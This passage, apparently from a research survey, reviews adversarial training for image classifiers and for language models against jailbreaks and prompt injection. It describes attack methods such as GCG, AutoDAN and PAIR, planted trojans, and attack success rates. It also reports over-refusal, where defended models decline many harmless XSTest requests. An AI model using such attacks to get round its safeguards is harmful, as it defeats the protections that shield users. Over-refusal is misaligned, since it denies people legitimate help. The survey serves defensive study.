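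This model loses its protection without rejection, which is why it scored zero in the retest by Scionis and colleagues. The retest counted every wrong label as a success, including those the model would have rejected, so the score doesn't refute the defence. An ordinary minimal-perturbation attack wouldn't be a fair test either, because it stops just past the boundary, where confidence is low and rejection works best. The evaluator has to search for the smallest change that produces a wrong label with enough confidence to pass the threshold. A large κ is a natural starting point for that search.

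### Telling the network how strong the attack is

Even within L∞, a model trained for one budget does worse at others. In September 2026, Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, proposed a network that takes the expected budget as a second input. Their Threat Conditional Network, or TCN, adjusts each internal channel $h$ (the network's response to one learned pattern) according to the budget ε:

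$$h' = \big(1+\Gamma(\epsilon)\big)\,h + B(\epsilon).$$

A small additional network computes the scale Γ and the offset $B$ from ε. This adds 4.6% to the parameters of a ResNet-18 and almost nothing to its running time. In training, each attack uses a randomly drawn budget, which is also given to the network. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the budget was zero in three-sevenths of the draws and evenly split among 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 in the rest.

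Hou and Liu tested what happens when the stated budget is wrong, using PGD with 20 steps. Some of their CIFAR-10 results were:

| Network | Budget stated | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCN | the true one | 93.9% | 87.5% | 80.5% | 66.4% | 45.2% | 74.7% |
| TCN | 0 | 93.9% | 86.6% | 74.5% | 44.9% | 11.7% | 62.3% |
| TCN | 1/255 | 92.9% | 87.5% | 79.5% | 58.1% | 22.2% | 68.0% |
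| TCN | 8/255 | 87.4% | 83.7% | 79.6% | 69.8% | 45.2% | 73.1% |
| Trained at 8/255 | none | 84.1% | 80.3% | 75.8% | 65.7% | 43.1% | 69.8% |

Underestimating the attack's strength is much worse than overestimating it. When the network's second input, the expected attack strength, is set to zero, accuracy under an 8/255 attack is only 11.7%, whereas setting it to 8/255 lowers accuracy on clean pictures by 6.4 points. Under a 4/255 attack, overstating the strength even gives higher accuracy than stating it correctly. A defender who can't tell how strong the attack will be should therefore always set the input to 8/255, but this gives up most of the gain in clean accuracy that the input was meant to provide.

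TCN also worked at budgets not used in training. Set to the next higher training budget, it scored 57.6% at 6/255, compared with 54.5% for the model trained at 8/255. An ensemble of five separately trained models, with almost five times as many parameters as TCN, averaged only 65.1% across the budgets in the table.

These results look weaker under AutoAttack. Hou and Liu claim that TCN matches or beats the best specialist at every budget and under every attack, but their own figures contradict this:

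| Network | Attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 trained at the tested budget | AutoAttack | 83.7% | 75.0% | 56.1% | 31.3% |
| ResNet-18 TCN, true budget stated | AutoAttack | 84.3% | 73.9% | 54.7% | 25.3% |
| WideResNet trained at the tested budget | AutoAttack | 85.7% | 77.5% | 63.1% | 37.5% |
| WideResNet TCN, true budget stated | AutoAttack | 86.4% | 76.0% | 52.8% | 24.5% |

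At 8/255, switching from PGD to AutoAttack lowers the ResNet-18 specialist's score by 12 points and TCN's by 20. TCN may partly obstruct PGD's gradients, or it may be harder to attack with 20 steps of PGD. The specialists are also a weak baseline, since Croce and Hein's L∞-trained ResNet-18 kept 48.1% accuracy at the same budget under two of the attacks in AutoAttack. Hou and Liu leave estimating an unknown budget to future work.

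## Does training on small continuous changes protect language models?

An image attacker can raise one colour value by 1/255, but a text attacker can't make a change that small. A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and a text attacker can only swap, add or remove whole tokens. Inside the model, each token becomes an embedding, a long vector of numbers. Anyone running the model on their own computer can shift that vector by as little as they like. The shifted vector usually matches no token, so an attacker who can only type text can't produce it.

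Several defences train on such shifts to try to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get answers the model was trained to refuse. These defences use the most damaging shift within a limit rather than the smallest shift that causes an error, so their results are only indirect evidence on whether resisting minimal-perturbation attacks protects against other attacks.

Training on small continuous changes typically limits each change to 5% to 10% of an average embedding's length. Two embeddings of length 1 at right angles to each other are 1.41 apart, so swapping one for the other is a change 14 to 28 times the limit. Many text attacks also add tokens, which shifting the existing embeddings cannot reproduce.

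### Shifting the embeddings

R2D2, an earlier method by Mazeika and colleagues, trained a model on text attacks found by GCG, a program that searches for a string of tokens to add to a request. The search was very slow. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, replaced it with a search over embeddings. Their continuous adversarial training, or CAT, works as follows:

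1. Take a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $\hat y$ and a fixed refusal $y$.
2. Add a shift $\delta_i$ to the embedding of each token in the request. Use ten gradient steps to make the harmful answer more probable, keeping the L2 length of every shift within ε.
3. Update the model so that, with the shifts in place, the refusal becomes more probable and the harmful answer less so.
4. Mix in ordinary conversations, about seven for each harmful request, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything.

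If $E(x)$ stands for the embeddings and $p_\theta$ for the model's probabilities, the training objective is

$$\min_\theta\ -\mathbb E\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid E(x)+\delta)-\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid E(x)+\delta)\big]-\mathbb E_{\text{ordinary}}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

Xhonneux and colleagues tested the trained models on 40 harmful requests with three text attacks. Besides GCG, they used AutoDAN, which evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm, and PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request. The table gives each attack's success rate before and after CAT, and the share of 40 simple harmless requests that each model answered.

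| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2B | 70% → 5% | 12.5% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% | 100% → 100% |
| Phi-3-Mini, 3.8B | 25% → 5% | 12.5% → 2.5% | 40% → 40% | 97.5% → 65% |
| Mistral, 7B | 87.5% → 17.5% | 65% → 0% | 90% → 77.5% | 100% → 100% |
| Zephyr, 7B | 75% → 5% | 60% → 0% | 87.5% → 10% | 100% → 99% |
| Llama 2, 7B | 42.5% → 5% | 10% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 97.5% → 95% |

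Training on small continuous changes protected every model tested against GCG and AutoDAN, but it didn't reliably protect them against PAIR. A variant called CAPO stopped all three attacks on Phi-3-Mini, and the model still answered 90% of the harmless requests. CAPO needs no ordinary conversations for training because it compares the model's answers with those of the original model.

The gain came from the shifts themselves. When the researchers trained Gemma with the CAPO loss but no shifts, GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 points, or one request out of 40.

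CAT also needed far fewer queries than R2D2. It used 20 per training example instead of 2,570, and 234,000 for the whole training instead of 166 million, a reduction of about 700 times. The paper's headline figure of 299 times is for CAPO. The cost difference was smaller according to a later estimate, which put the computing time for training Zephyr at about $192 with R2D2 and $20 with CAT.

### Shifting the hidden layers

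Latent adversarial training (LAT) makes the change deeper in the model. A language model passes its embeddings through layers, and each layer adds its output to a running set of vectors called the residual stream. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) shifted this stream at the fourth of 32 layers in a Llama 2 model. They limited the norm of the shift, chose the shift that most reduced the probability of a desirable text, and trained the model to produce that text anyway.

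"Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training" tests latent adversarial training (LAT), which makes small changes to the activations in a model's hidden layers during training. The researchers didn't expect real attackers to reach those layers. They hoped that later layers represent meaning more directly, so that a small change there might trigger failures that are hard to find by searching through prompts. They tested whether the model forgot undesirable text and "trojans", which are hidden triggers they had planted, but they didn't test jailbreaks. On undesirable text, LAT did at least as well as adversarial training that changes the input embeddings. On trojans, it did better with one dataset and worse with the other, and some runs of both methods made a trojan harder to remove.

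Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the shift a specific target. For each harmful request, they looked for shifts that made the model give a particular harmful answer, then trained it to refuse with those shifts in place. They changed the residual stream at four layers, with a separate L2 limit at each, and only at the positions of the request's tokens. They combined this with embedding training, and on Llama 3 8B they found:

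| Training | PAIR | GCG | Most successful of six attacks | Harmless requests answered | Relative computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.9% | 19.7% | 48.8% | 100% | 0 |
| Refusals, no shifts | 14.3% | 3.9% | 14.3% | 100% | 1 |
| Refusals with both kinds of shift | 3.3% | 0.9% | 6.8% | 99.8% | 9 |

Ordinary refusal training accounts for much of the improvement, but it made the model more vulnerable to PAIR. Adding small continuous changes to the training reversed that effect. On Llama 2, the combined method needed over 700 times fewer queries and about 36 times fewer GPU hours than R2D2. Sheshadri and colleagues could still jailbreak the Llama 3 model by hand.

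### Combining shifts with real text

Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) retested the Zephyr models in *MixAT* and got very different results. PAIR succeeded on 42.5% of requests against the CAT model, compared with the 10% reported by Xhonneux and colleagues. Against R2D2 it succeeded on 7.5%, whereas Xhonneux and colleagues had reported 40% in one place and 60% in another. The two teams therefore ranked the defences in opposite orders under attacks they both call PAIR. They used slightly different sets of 40 requests, but that alone seems unlikely to explain gaps this large.

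The harmless requests were also too easy a test. The CAT model answered 97.5% of a simple set but only 51% of XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests designed to catch models that refuse too much. The undefended model answered 99% of XSTest, so some of the CAT model's protection came from refusing requests that merely looked suspicious.

The method that Dékány and colleagues proposed, MixAT, first rephrases the harmful request in ordinary words and then shifts the embeddings of the rephrased version. If $R(x)$ is the set of rephrasings and $B$ the set of permitted shifts, it trains on the combined set $R(x)+B$. The next table gives the share of requests that at least one of seven attacks, including simply asking, got the model to answer:

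| Model | No defence | Shifts only (CAT) | Rephrased text only | Both combined (MixAT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 100% | 67.5% | 77.5% | 15% |
| Llama 3 8B | 90% | 82.5% | 70% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100% | 92.5% | 85% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 100% | 82.5% | 100% | 7.5% |

Neither kind of training alone gave much protection against an attacker who could choose among the attacks, but combining them did. Training on both kinds separately, $R(x)\cup B$, was less effective, with attack success rates of 22.5% on Zephyr and 37.5% on Llama 3. Preparing all the training attacks in advance on the original model, instead of updating them as the model trained, roughly doubled the attack success rate on both models.

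MixAT trained for fewer steps than CAT, so it took less computing time and cost about $11 on Zephyr. Adding GCG examples lowered the attack success rate further, to 7.5% on Zephyr and 15% on Llama 3, but raised the Zephyr cost to $80. The MixAT models still refused too often, answering only 40% to 74% of XSTest.

### A stronger test

The low success rates didn't survive the next evaluation. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, tested the same methods on 100 other harmful requests, drawing several answers for each prompt. One of their attacks used a separate text generator, a diffusion language model, to produce varied, natural-sounding prompts. They also used this generator to build a defence of their own, DAT, which trains on such prompts with embedding shifts added. For Llama 3 8B they found:

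| Attack | No defence | CAT | MixAT with GCG | Natural prompts only | DAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 39% | 4% | 4% | 20% | 8% |
| PAIR | 30% | 13% | 3% | 13% | 8% |
| Many random alterations | 99% | 0% | 2% | 88% | 0% |
| Natural prompts | 98% | 88% | 77% | 23% | 32% |
| At least one attack | 100% | 88% | 77% | 88% | 36% |
| XSTest requests answered | 66% | 46% | 46% | 54% | 46% |

The LAT model did no better than CAT, with at least one attack succeeding on 94% of requests. MixAT with GCG scored 77% here, compared with 15% on Llama 3 in its makers' own test. The two tests used different requests, attacks and automatic judges, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the lower one clearly didn't measure robustness to unfamiliar attacks.

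Hu and colleagues explain the gap by arguing that embedding shifts cover only the neighbourhood of each training prompt. This protects against attacks tuned to one model's weaknesses, but a few hundred training prompts cover a small part of the ways a person might naturally ask for the same thing. The table supports this, since training on shifts alone stopped the random alterations but not the natural prompts, while training on natural prompts alone did nearly the reverse. In a separate experiment, increasing the number of natural training prompts per request from 1 to 16 cut the success rate of natural prompts from 54% to 22%.

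DAT's 36% deserves some caution because the strongest attack in the test uses the same kind of generator that produced DAT's training prompts. A fairer test of transfer would use natural prompts from a source not used in DAT's training.

### Training on text attacks after all

Recent work on another threat, prompt injection, has returned to training on text. In this attack, the user is honest, but a document or website that the model reads contains hidden instructions. Meta-SecAlign, an existing defence, trains a model on fixed text attacks. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) notes that fixed attacks succeed against the trained model less than 10% of the time, but the strongest adaptive attacks succeed more than 95% of the time.

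Chen and colleagues therefore trained on strong text attacks, using PAIR to find the best of 240 attempts for each example, and also changed the training loss. The most successful of three adaptive attacks worked 13.3% of the time against the resulting model, compared with 94.0% against Meta-SecAlign. The model showed no noticeable loss on nine tests of ordinary ability. It also resisted instructions hidden in images, which the researchers had not aimed for.

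### How does this compare with image classifiers?

For both image and language models, adversarial training protects less as attacks become less like those used in training. L∞ training on images carried over well to L2 attacks and poorly to rotations. Embedding training carried over well to added strings and random alterations, less reliably to PAIR's rewriting, and hardly at all to varied natural prompts. An image experiment by Casper and colleagues fits this pattern. Most of the ResNet-50 versions they trained on norm-bounded pixel changes became less robust to 18 unfamiliar distortions, while LAT gave a better balance of clean and robust accuracy.

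An attacker who controls an image file can make every change used in norm-bounded training, but an attacker who writes text can't make any of the embedding shifts used to train language models. A language model may therefore fail under a small shift yet resist every prompt. Training a model to resist all the permitted shifts also doesn't guarantee that it will resist even a single change to the text.

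That makes the success against GCG more surprising, and it has been only partly explained. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, studied a much simplified transformer that learns a linear rule from examples in its prompt. They proved an upper limit on its error when an attacker alters the last few examples, and this limit falls as the shifts used in training grow. Altering the last examples corresponds to adding a string to a request, so the proof applies to the attack where transfer is strongest but doesn't cover natural rewording.

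Related results suggest that protection can also extend to changes larger than those used in training. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that training on added strings of one length protects against strings that are quadratically longer. Image classifiers, by contrast, often lose much of their robustness when changes slightly exceed the limit used in training.

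Gradient masking, which made many image models look more robust in tests than they were, does not seem to explain CAT's results. When Xhonneux and colleagues removed the limit on how far the embedding attack could shift the embeddings, it broke every model they tried, so the gradients still led to harmful answers.

None of these studies measured the smallest shift that produces a harmful answer, and Hu and colleagues limited only the number of steps used to find their training shifts, not the length of the shifts. In the closest thing to a direct test, Xhonneux and colleagues compared how well several versions of Gemma resisted bounded embedding attacks with how well they resisted GCG. The correlation was 0.99, but the reported p-value of 0.0075 suggests that the comparison included only four models.
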